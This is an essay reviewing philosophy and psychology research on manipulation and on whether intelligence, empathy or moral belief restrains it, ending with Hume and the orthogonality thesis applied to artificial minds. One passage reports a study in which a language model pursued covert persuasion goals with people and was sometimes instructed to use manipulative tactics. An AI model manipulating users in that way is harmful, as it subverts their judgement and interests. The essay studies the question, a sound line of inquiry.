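# Whether moral belief, empathy and instinct keep intelligent agents from manipulating others

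## What counts as manipulation, and what could hold an agent back from it?

Manipulation is influencing someone by tricking them, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement, without using force or honest reasoning. The idea that leaders gain and keep power this way goes back at least to the ancient Greeks, and Machiavelli recommended manipulation to rulers. Philosophers took up everyday manipulation late, partly through medical ethics, where a patient's consent may not count if a doctor manipulated her into giving it. People who could manipulate others might be held back by a belief that it is wrong, empathy for the target, an inborn reluctance to deceive or hurt, or fear of getting caught. Greater intelligence might strengthen any of these restraints, weaken them or leave them unchanged.

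The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still make her feel guilty about her plan (a guilt trip), threaten to sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes ahead (emotional blackmail), exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, or undermine her confidence in her own judgement until she relies on his (gaslighting). Most people would call all of these tactics manipulation, though the details matter. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may be fair.

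### What the tactics have in common

One natural answer, that Irving manipulates Tonya by bypassing her reason, is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it would fit subliminal advertising most clearly if, as legend has it, a message the viewer never notices could make her buy a drink. But it excludes everything on Irving's list, because each of his tactics leaves Tonya to weigh the guilt or the lost friendship and then decide. A looser version would cover any influence that does not work through reflection, which includes far too much. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping his date will feel attracted to him without reflecting on why. Few people would call him a manipulator.

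Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a popular variant, that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk replies in *(Online) Manipulation* with a counterexample from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which nothing about the influence need be hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels.

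Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about Janice. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman did not act manipulatively, because the buyer noticed. But whether he acted manipulatively ought to depend on what he did, not on how sharp the buyer was. Someone who thinks manipulation has to be hidden could claim instead that manipulators at least try to hide their influence. That would cover the salesman but not Janice's father, who may not have tried to hide his.

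Noggle's (1996) *Manipulative Actions* proposes a trickery account, on which a manipulator tries to lead his victim astray. Noggle pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of these levers away from its ideal. This account covers Iago, who convinces Othello of his wife's infidelity largely by insinuation. It also covers some cases in which nobody comes to believe anything false. Suppose Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing the restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. Gretel already knew what he wanted, but he sulks to make his preference weigh more with her than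 it should.

Plain nagging is harder to classify. A teenager who asks for a new phone all day tricks no one, and the parent who gives in may have an accurate view of the phone, the teenager and the requests.

Pressure seems to explain nagging better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on informed consent in 1986, described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it and could say no, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. On this account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. But manipulation can also occur without pressure, as when Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicions.

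Joining the accounts with an "or", as several philosophers have done, covers most cases but doesn't explain why trickery and pressure should share a name. Noggle has since suggested that both work by inducing a mistake. The victim of trickery ends up with a faulty belief or emotion, while the victim of pressure acts against her own better judgement, like the parent who buys the phone knowing it is a bad idea. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition will succeed and that we recognise manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples. Each published a book on the subject in 2025, and De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, introduce a debate between the two for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. The question of restraint doesn't depend much on this dispute, which is mostly about borderline cases, and all parties can agree that Iago is a manipulator.

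### Whether a manipulator has to mean it

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss an example invented by the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologizes for having manipulated a friend but adds that he did not mean to and had no idea he was doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that manipulation requires some kind of intention, though it is less clear which kind. Baron's own requirement is fairly weak. The manipulator must aim to get the other person to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, but he need not be aware that he has this aim.

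On Noggle's 1996 account, the manipulator must also be trying to move his victim away from what he himself considers her ideal condition. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, illustrates the problem with a character named Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal condition when their beliefs, desires and emotions serve him. He deceives them and plays on their feelings whenever it suits him. Because he never tries to move anyone away from what he considers ideal, the definition implies that he never manipulates anyone, which is very hard to accept.

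The weakest requirement on offer is the one Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls the indifference view. Its earlier and more exact form has two parts:

- the manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel a certain thing, by some method;
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's view, a manipulator need not want to trick or harm anyone. Egon counts as one, and so does a politician who offers voters good arguments only because she thinks they are the likeliest way to win. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk adds the owner of a website who lets software try out different designs and install whichever sells best. If that design traps customers in subscriptions, the owner has acted manipulatively out of carelessness (whether the software itself can manipulate is a separate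 question). The view is so broad that it also counts parents who steer small children without explaining anything as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

If Klenk is right, a lack of malice doesn't keep an agent from manipulating others. An agent that has goals involving other people, and no particular concern for their reasons, will manipulate them whenever that is what works. Restraint then has to come from something present in the agent or its surroundings.

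### Harmful manipulation

Some manipulation seems harmless or even right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recasts Tonya as a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving as the interrogator who must find out where. In another version, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to help her stay away. Sport and card games are also full of misdirection that nobody resents. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because much of it consists of smoothing over awkwardness and calming people's insecurities.

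*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for herself, and it occurs whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action goes against her interests. In the study's view, all manipulation involves process harm, but something weightier can still justify it, as in the bomb case. Restraint matters most when there is no such justification. Harmful manipulation is therefore manipulation that subverts someone's judgement or sets back her interests without a justification of comparable weight.

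### Being able to and wanting to

Whether Irving could manipulate Tonya and whether he would are different questions, though they are easy to confuse, and a remark such as "she's too clever to be trusted" treats them as one. The first is about ability, which requires Irving to know what Tonya is afraid of, whose good opinion she values, and how she behaves when she feels guilty. Todd suspects that this kind of insight into the target is part of what "manipulation" means. He considers a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead, because he earns a dollar for each car that arrives there. The travellers will feel duped but probably not manipulated, and Todd's explanation is that the trick relies only on people's general readiness to believe directions.

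The second question is about motive, which an agent's insight into other people does not determine. A good therapist knows which remarks would make a patient dependent on her and does not make them, while a clumsy manipulator may try constantly and fail.

Akbulut and colleagues found a related gap between attempting manipulation and succeeding at it. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom talked with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, while the rest read static information cards. In every conversation the model had a covert goal, such as winning the person over to a policy. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in some versions but not in others. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic with those instructions, compared with 8.8% without them. Both versions changed people's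 minds more often than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two. In the conversations about investments and health supplements, the instructions did help on some measures, so the link between trying and succeeding is inconsistent. Their measure of success also counts people whom the model persuaded by fair argument, so it measures influence in general.

How often people manipulate others depends on what they want, what they can do and what they think they can get away with, so neither figure measures motive.

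Several terms from psychology mainly describe abilities. *Intelligence* is skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and in studies of people it usually means a score on reasoning tests. *Emotional intelligence* is skill at reading, understanding and managing emotions, both one's own and other people's. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what another person thinks or feels. All three would help Irving comfort Tonya as much as they would help him choose his tactic.

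*Affective empathy* is different, although everyday speech uses one word for both. It means feeling something in response to what another person feels, such as distress at their distress. If Irving has it, Tonya's guilt will be unpleasant for him too, and he may stop for that reason. He may also have a *moral conviction* about what he is doing, meaning an attitude he holds as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. Thinking that guilt trips are undignified would not qualify. *Moral identity* is how central being a moral person is to his idea of who he is, and two people with the same conviction can differ a good deal in this. An *instinct* is an inborn tendency to feel or act in some way without first reasoning about it. The word is imprecise, since a reaction that feels instinctive may come from training so early that nobody remembers it.

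An *internal restraint* is anything within Irving that makes him unwilling to manipulate, such as a belief, feeling, habit or aversion. An *external restraint* is anything outside him that makes manipulation bad for him or ineffective, such as punishment, the loss of his reputation, or Tonya having learned to be wary of him. Fear of punishment is something he feels, but it counts as external here because it lasts only as long as he expects the punishment. The practical test is what he does when he is sure nobody will find out.

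Much of the evidence about these restraints in people consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures are related. Its square is the share of variation they have in common. An *r* of -0.3 between empathy and manipulativeness would mean that more empathic people tend to manipulate less, but the two measures would share only 9% of their variation, and the correlation would not show that one causes the other. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger or more precise ones. This makes its average steadier than any single result, but it does not remove a flaw that all the studies share, such as relying on manipulative people to describe themselves honestly on a questionnaire.

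## Are more intelligent people more manipulative, or less?

Two popular ideas about clever people and manipulation contradict each other. One is the evil genius, like Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*, who sees through everybody and uses them. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) connects this image with Hervey Cleckley, who listed "good intelligence" among the features of psychopathy in 1941, in one of the earliest clinical descriptions of the condition.

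The other idea is that clever people could manipulate others but hold back because they find it distasteful. Most of us would call it fair for two equally matched people to try to persuade each other, since either might fail. But if one is far better at it, the other person's wishes hardly affect what happens, and he starts to seem to be using her. Someone who notices this advantage in himself may grow uneasy about asking for favours or even giving his opinion, until he mostly goes along with what others suggest. On this view, the social awkwardness of some very intelligent people is a self-imposed handicap.

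This theory is flattering, which is a reason to distrust it. People who are bad at socializing would rather believe that they are too good at it. Influencing people takes a lot of practice, and someone who excels at mathematics may never have had any. Many intelligent people also get on well with others and benefit from it. Someone who reads people poorly and cares little about status would tend to avoid social competition anyway, and might only later come to see this as a principle.

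Neither idea does well against the evidence.

### General intelligence

Most of the research concerns three personality traits, which the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped in 2002 as the Dark Triad. *Machiavellianism* is a cynical, strategic readiness to use other people. *Narcissism* is an inflated view of oneself and a hunger for admiration. *Psychopathy* combines callousness and lack of remorse with manipulativeness and antisocial conduct. Paulhus and Williams suggested that more intelligent people might suffer less for treating others badly. If so, intelligence should correlate positively with these traits. If intelligent people refrain from manipulation, the correlation should be negative. But it could also be negative because less intelligent people turn to manipulation when they can't get what they want in more respectable ways. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues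 (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, call this last explanation the compensatory hypothesis.

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples totaling 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. Average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from -0.05 to 0.03, and none differed significantly from zero. Even at a correlation of 0.05, intelligence and the trait would share only 0.25% of their variation.

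An average near zero can hide real correlations that cancel out, and the individual results differed by more than chance would explain. More intelligent people were slightly more Machiavellian among students (0.08) but slightly less so among other adults (-0.04). O'Boyle and colleagues suspect that the link is stronger in jobs where success depends on handling people, but they had no data to test this.

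These results also depend on manipulative people describing themselves honestly, and the more intelligent ones may be better at spotting which answers look bad. If so, questionnaires will understate manipulativeness most in the intelligent manipulators that the evil-genius idea describes, and a real positive correlation between intelligence and manipulativeness could disappear from the data.

The evidence on psychopathy is less exposed to this problem. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, collected 143 studies and included offenders and psychiatric patients, whom O'Boyle and colleagues had left out. Most of the psychopathy studies used the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which an assessor completes after interviewing the person and reading their records. Across 152 results from 34,253 people, the average correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was -0.08. For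 Machiavellianism and narcissism it was 0.02, but Michels had at most 15 results for each.

One finding complicates this. When Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, with 966 people in total, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was -0.32, although most of the studies had shown only about -0.1 separately. Perhaps each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation by itself, for example if some samples came from places where people had both lower test scores and more psychopathic traits. Michels puts more trust in the average of over a hundred results, which seems right.

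In Michels's data, the part of psychopathy that correlates negatively with intelligence is mostly impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime, which have little to do with manipulation. Michels found no relation between intelligence and the interpersonal facet of psychopathy, which covers superficial charm, grandiosity and a tendency to manipulate people.

Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found almost the same overall result as Michels (-0.07), but when they split psychopathy into its facets, the interpersonal facet had a positive correlation with intelligence of 0.14. The affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, had a negative correlation of -0.16. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that more intelligent people are slightly more charming and manipulative but slightly less cold.

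I wouldn't put much weight on the 0.14. It only just reached statistical significance, in an analysis that included dozens of such tests, and it disappeared for verbal intelligence alone (-0.03), which one would expect to help most in talking people into things. The result for callousness is more solid, because it appeared for verbal and non-verbal intelligence as well as for the overall score. It is the best support in these data for the idea that clever people hold back from manipulating others, but it accounts for less than 3% of the variation, and the more intelligent people were no less manipulative despite being less callous.

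The result for Machiavellianism may still change. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* (2024) cites a newer meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that did find a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). It also cites Kowalski and colleagues, who attributed a positive link to the tactical and analytical side of the trait. Michels points out that trying to scheme in complicated ways is different from being able to. There is no convincing evidence that people who score high on Machiavellianism questionnaires plan their manipulation carefully.

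### Emotional intelligence

General intelligence may be the wrong ability to look at, since being good at pattern puzzles won't tell Irving what makes Tonya feel guilty.

*The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) combined 38 studies. It found that emotional intelligence had a correlation of -0.29 with Machiavellianism, -0.17 with psychopathy and 0.02 with narcissism. Some researchers worry that people who understand others' emotions can exploit them, but if emotionally intelligent people commonly did so, these correlations should be positive. Miao and colleagues adjusted the figures for imprecise measurement, which made them stronger than the raw correlations. The narcissism figure is the least secure because the analysis found signs of severe publication bias, meaning that studies with certain results were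 probably less likely to get published.

Some of the emotional intelligence tests ask people how good they are with emotions, while others have right and wrong answers. The type of test made little difference to the results. Machiavellianism had a correlation of -0.27 with self-described emotional intelligence and -0.31 with tested ability, so the negative correlation can't just be due to cynical people describing themselves in unflattering terms. The results for psychopathy depended much more on how psychopathy was measured, which makes them weak evidence about psychopathy in general. Its correlation with emotional intelligence was -0.43 when measured with the Dirty Dozen, a twelve-item questionnaire that covers the whole Dark Triad, and -0.03 when measured with Hare's checklist.

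Miao and colleagues think Machiavellians are worse with emotions because they have less empathy, which the researchers regard as a core part of emotional intelligence. But Peter Salovey and John Mayer, in an influential early article, defined empathy as both cognitive and affective. If a test measures how much people share others' feelings as well as how well they read them, a callous person will score lower even if he reads people perfectly well, and some of the negative correlation will come from how the skill is defined. People who don't care about others may also never bother to learn much about their feelings. All of these explanations could hold even if emotional skill doesn't make people kinder.

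*Emotional intelligence and the dark triad* (2024) found a similar pattern for Machiavellianism among managers. Those who scored high on all seven dimensions of emotional intelligence averaged 11.8 on a Machiavellianism scale, compared with 13.8 for another group. The two groups did not differ significantly in psychopathy or narcissism.

So emotionally skilled people are, on average, somewhat less Machiavellian. That still leaves open what happens when someone is both.

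### Skill and motive together

In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) examined this question in two studies of emotion-regulation knowledge, the part of emotional intelligence that involves knowing how best to change one's emotions so that a situation turns out well. They expected this knowledge to help people do whatever they were already inclined to do, because earlier research had found that people who regulate their emotions effectively are better at achieving their goals.

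The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* describes the first study, which looked at good motives. Participants filled in a survey on their moral identity, which focused on kindness and compassion, then played a game in which each person decided how many points to take from a common pool. Taking more points improved a player's own chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a stronger moral identity were more generous to the group, and the difference was larger among people who knew more about regulating emotions.

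In the second study, the researchers measured Machiavellianism instead, for example by asking people whether they agreed that anyone who trusts others completely is asking for trouble. They also asked people about their own bad behaviour at work, such as publicly embarrassing someone. More Machiavellian people reported treating their colleagues worse. Again, the difference was larger among those who knew more about regulating emotions.

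Davis and Nichols (2016), in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, point out that Côté and colleagues found no direct link between emotion-regulation knowledge and bad behaviour. Instead, this knowledge widened the gap between people who had a motive to behave badly and people who didn't. If it improved or corrupted people's characters, it should have pushed everyone in the same direction. Someone who wants to humiliate a rival might do it more effectively by staying calm and waiting for the right moment, while someone who wants to be fair might use the same self-control to resist taking extra points.

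Côté told the Association for Psychological Science that "emotional intelligence is not character." He compares it to verbal or mathematical skill, which people can use for moral or selfish goals. *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* (2018) interprets the two studies similarly, with ability improving performance and personality determining what the person is trying to do.

This also explains how the average correlations can be reassuring even though some individuals are manipulative. Miao and colleagues found that Machiavellians tend to have less emotional intelligence than other people, but Côté and colleagues found that Machiavellians who do have it behave worse. The second finding matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular skilled person.

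The evidence is limited, though. Neither study observed anyone manipulating others. The researchers relied on people to admit to publicly embarrassing a colleague, which is cruel but need not involve trickery or pressure. The studies also covered different motives, so we can't tell from them what happens in someone who is Machiavellian and also cares about being moral.

A few other findings also suggest that people use emotional skill to serve their motives. Davis and Nichols describe work by Austin and colleagues in which people who rated their own emotional intelligence highly were more likely to do things like worsen other people's moods, but only if they were also disagreeable. Moeller and Kwantes found that people with more emotional skill were more confrontational if they thought confrontation was a good way to negotiate. But Bacon and Regan found that high emotional intelligence went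 with fewer Machiavellian tactics in males and more in females, which we would not expect if skill simply served motive.

It is less clear whether general intelligence amplifies motives in the same way. Michels notes that researchers have often discussed the possibility that intelligence and psychopathy combine to affect crime, but have yet to explore how intelligence and the Dark Triad combine to affect what people achieve.

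### Lying when nobody can check

Economists can measure dishonesty without asking people what they are like. They have someone roll a die in private and pay him according to the number he reports. Nobody can tell whether a given person lied, but if everyone is honest, the reports will average about 3.5 and each number will come up about a sixth of the time.

Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die and report the result. Each point was worth half an hour's early release from the base on Thursday, so a soldier who reported a six could leave three hours early. The average report was 3.87. The army gives each recruit a score before service. Soldiers who scored below 52, the minimum for officer training, reported 4.21 on average. Those who scored 52 or more reported 3.5 on average, as expected from honest reports.

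However, the army score measures more than intelligence. It combines ability tests with the recruit's school record and, for men, a long interview in which trained interviewers look for signs of dishonesty. The written tests also include the same question in several forms to catch inconsistent answers. So the army may simply be good at picking out honest people.

To separate these explanations, Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment in a Jerusalem shopping mall with 156 civilians who had completed their military service. This time each point was worth 10 shekels, a little under three dollars. The civilians also took two tests of reasoning. One was a short version of Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about visual patterns. The other was the cognitive reflection test, which has three questions, each with an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong.

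Among people who solved nine or fewer of the twelve Raven puzzles, 47.5% said they had rolled a six, compared with about 11% of those who solved eleven or twelve. On the cognitive reflection test, the figure fell from 41.5% of people with no correct answers to 7.7% of people with three. People's answers to direct questions about how honest they were did not predict their reports.

But honest people would report a six about 17% of the time, not 11%. The best Raven scorers also reported a one, two or three only 37% to 42% of the time, when it should have been half. About half of their reports were therefore fours and fives, compared with a third for a fair die. Some of the cleverest civilians may have lied too, but picked a number that looked less suspicious. Ruffle and Tobol similarly suggest that the soldiers reported fewer sixes than fives because leaving the base three hours early could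 have made a soldier look dishonest to his friends. At least among the civilians, then, higher intelligence went with less greedy lying, but not necessarily with honesty.

Other studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether there is a link at all. Ruffle and Tobol cite 1928 research in which Hartshorne and May estimated a correlation of -0.5 to -0.6 between intelligence and deception in children. That correlation is far stronger than any in the Dark Triad studies, but children who struggle at school also have more to gain from cheating on tests. In more recent experiments, Gino and Ariely found no significant correlation between intelligence and dishonesty, while Fosgaard and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive reflection scores were more likely to cheat.

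It may also matter who benefits from the lie. *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (Drouvelis and Pearce, 2021) used the die-roll task to compare people with high and low scores on a Raven test. Lying earned money either for the liar or for a charity. High scorers were honest when the money was for themselves but lied when it was for charity. According to another version of the paper's summary, low scorers lied in both cases.

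Drouvelis and Pearce made much weaker claims in their later journal article, *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2023). They had added a second task, the mind game, in which people silently make a choice and report it afterwards. They now reported "some evidence" that people lie more for a charity, and only "limited evidence" that more intelligent people increase their lying when a charity benefits. Their summary also left out the honesty of high scorers in the selfish condition. They explain the results by people's concern for their self-image, which a lie for charity presumably damages less than a selfish one. That is plausible for people in general, but there is little evidence that it applies especially to intelligent people. If it did, it would be worrying, because an intelligent person who gives up his scruples for a good cause might also manipulate people whenever he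 can tell himself that it is for their own good.

### From lying to manipulating

Lying about a die roll is dishonest, but it is hardly manipulation because, like the false directions to Minsk, it takes no insight into what the other person wants or fears. Someone who refuses to lie about a die roll might still be willing to guilt-trip a friend, which can be done without saying anything false.

Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues (2017) studied behaviour closer to manipulation. *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* reports three studies in which people could choose whether to be honest. Science in Poland's *Intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* describes a task modelled on speed dating and done in a brain scanner. Participants tried to win over as many potential dates as possible, and the questions made it obvious which answer the other person was hoping for.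 Participants did not know the study's real purpose. Extraverts with high IQs deceived their dates more often than introverts or less intelligent extraverts did.

This looks a lot like what Côté and colleagues found. High intelligence was associated with deception in extraverts but not in introverts. Extraverts perhaps cared more about winning strangers over. However, the researchers had told everyone to try to win, so some participants may have thought of lying as part of the game.

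Intelligent people may be more manipulative because they find lying easier. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (2023) discusses a theory that people in an awkward situation weigh the mental effort of each possible response. A lie takes effort to invent and keep consistent, so people with more mental capacity should be more willing to lie. But the evidence that intelligent people lie better is weak. In an earlier study, 55 people each told two true stories and one false one, and intelligence was unrelated to how many raters failed to identify the false one.

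People who *think* they are good liars seem to lie more. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (2019) found a correlation of 0.22 between how good people thought they were at deceiving others and how many lies they said they told per day. Confidence might encourage lying, or people who lie a lot might conclude that they must be good at it. Either way, the correlation counts a little against the idea that people refrain from deceiving others because they know they would succeed.

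### People the studies miss

Successful manipulators are hard to study. They have no reason to identify themselves on a questionnaire, and the clever ones may never end up in prison, where researchers do much of their work with Hare's checklist. The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence among prisoners could therefore be higher or lower than the correlation among everyone else.

Michels doubts that there are many gifted manipulators, because there is no convincing evidence that people with Dark Triad traits get ahead in life. I don't find this very reassuring, since a very good manipulator's success would look like anyone else's. O'Boyle and colleagues do mention that boldness predicts how well American presidents perform, which hints that such traits can help people succeed. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between intelligence and boldness and similar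 traits. But researchers disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy, and being calm and socially confident does not make someone manipulative.

The evidence is also weakest for the most intelligent people. Michels pooled seven datasets and found that a curve fitted the relationship between psychopathy and intelligence hardly any better than a straight line. But the 966 people in those datasets had an average IQ of 93, and given the spread of scores, probably only a handful had an IQ above 130. The analysis was therefore unlikely to detect a change in the relationship among exceptionally intelligent people. We also can't learn from studies of people what happens at levels of intelligence that no human has reached.

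## Why might intelligence alone give no restraint?

According to an old philosophical argument, intelligence helps an agent get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants. If so, someone who wants to use other people will do it more skilfully as he becomes cleverer, without gaining any reason to stop. The argument would apply at any level of intelligence, human or not.

### Clever people and good people

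In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a clever rogue who sees sharply how to get what he is after and is "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness." Socrates thinks people can acquire most good qualities by habit and practice, but he compares the power of thought to eyesight. It never loses its strength, and whether it does good or harm depends on where it is directed.

Plato believed that intelligence alone gives no restraint. He thought that a rogue freed early in life from his appetite for food and other pleasures would have seen the truth as keenly as he now sees his own advantage, so the rogue's intelligence is not of an inferior kind. Plato also seems to have believed that anyone who really knew what was good would pursue it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) quotes, thought this was why Plato would trust philosopher-kings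 with unchecked power.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a correct view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle thought that only good people can be practically wise, because reasoning about what to do starts from an assumption about what is best, and wicked people get that assumption wrong however well they reason afterwards.

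If Aristotle is right that only good people can be wise, then wise people don't swindle anyone. But this is little help in judging whether a clever stranger will swindle us, because we would have to find out whether he was good before we could call him wise.

Kant began his main argument in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* by saying that intelligence, wit and judgement are valuable but can become extremely harmful in someone whose will is not good. He said the same of self-control and calm deliberation, which ancient philosophers had praised without reservation. He thought coolness made a villain both more dangerous and more abominable. Côté and colleagues' findings about Machiavellian employees fit this rather well.

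### Hume on reason and desire

Plato, Aristotle and Kant thought that some higher kind of understanding or reason could guide people towards the good. David Hume thought that reason could not do this by itself. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he tried to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he meant any desire, aversion or emotion, including mild ones.

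Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. Abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, affects what we do only when we have a use for the answer. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what he must pay to settle it. Reasoning about causes and effects shows us how to get things we want or avoid things we fear, but if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, discovering the connection between them will not move us. Suppose Irving works out that Tonya can't bear to disappoint people. This matters to him only because of something he already cares about, such as getting his way or sparing her feelings.

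Hume then argued that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason can't produce an impulse to act, it can't produce one to refrain either. Whatever stops Irving must therefore be another passion, such as affection or shame. This argument is the basis for Hume's line that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

Hume's second argument was that only something that can be false can be contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but passions such as anger and thirst don't represent anything. We can call a passion unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a mistake. A man who wants a piece of fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But Hume would not accuse a man of reasoning badly for preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, as long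 as he had his facts right.

Hume offered an explanation for why so many people feel that reason restrains them. He thought that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are often so calm that we notice them only by their effects. Since reasoning is calm too, we confuse them with it. A clever person who believes he is too rational to manipulate anyone may have made this mistake. Ordinary kindness could be holding him back, and without it he might behave much worse even if he reasoned just as well.

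In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume applied the argument to morality. Moral opinions affect behaviour, since people often avoid doing something because they think it unjust. Hume held that reason alone could not have this effect, so he concluded that we can't discover right and wrong by reason alone.

Hume also argued that anyone who thinks the same moral truths bind every rational being must show both that such truths exist and that recognising them would move every well-disposed mind, however different those minds were in other ways. Both are needed because it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Hume thought that nobody could prove the second by argument, because we learn what causes what only from experience. Almost all the minds we have experience of are human.

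### Whether a belief can create a desire

The *Humean theory of motivation* is the view that belief alone never moves anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is probably still the dominant view, although Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, T. M. Scanlon and several other prominent philosophers reject it.

One of the main arguments that beliefs and desires are separate states compares how they respond to facts. If Irving believes that Tonya is at home and then finds her house empty, he should give up the belief. If he only wants her to be at home, the empty house gives him no reason to give up the desire. People should revise their beliefs to fit the world, but they act on their desires to make the world fit them. It is therefore hard to see how a single state could be both a belief and a desire.

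But a belief could still cause a desire without being one. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, defends this possibility with an example adapted from Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers in the southern United States, comes to believe that she has a duty to help, and starts giving a few hours a week to a boycott. Humeans have to assume that she already had some desire that helping would serve. Neil Sinhababu, for instance, suggests that she already wanted other people not to suffer, and treats her shock at the film as evidence. May thinks the belief could have given her a new desire to help that served no earlier one. He points out that we often explain actions by citing only what the person thought was right.

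Neither side has a decisive case. People are poor judges of their own motives, so it proves little that they mention a belief and no desire. But a Humean can always suggest a hidden desire after the event, which makes the theory hard to test on someone like Roberta, an ordinary human being who no doubt had plenty of desires before she saw the film.

If May is right, the belief that manipulation is wrong might restrain even an agent that had never cared about such things. Greater intelligence could then make agents less manipulative if it reliably led them to that belief.

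### The orthogonality thesis

The modern version of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill in pursuit of almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake.
3. Becoming more intelligent does not by itself give an agent new final goals or remove the ones it has.
4. An agent refrains from using an effective means to its goals only if something else it wants or dislikes counts against using it.
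5. Therefore, no level of intelligence is enough by itself to make an agent refrain from manipulating others when manipulation would work.

Someone who agrees with May about Roberta would probably reject premise 3, because a more intelligent agent might acquire beliefs that give it new goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended a closely related claim, which he named the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other final goals, nearly every point on the graph would represent a possible agent. For example, a brilliant agent might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

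Bostrom thinks this agent sounds absurd to us because human minds are the only intelligent ones we know well. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though they seem to have had little in common. Even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it might care about food, injury and its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of this.

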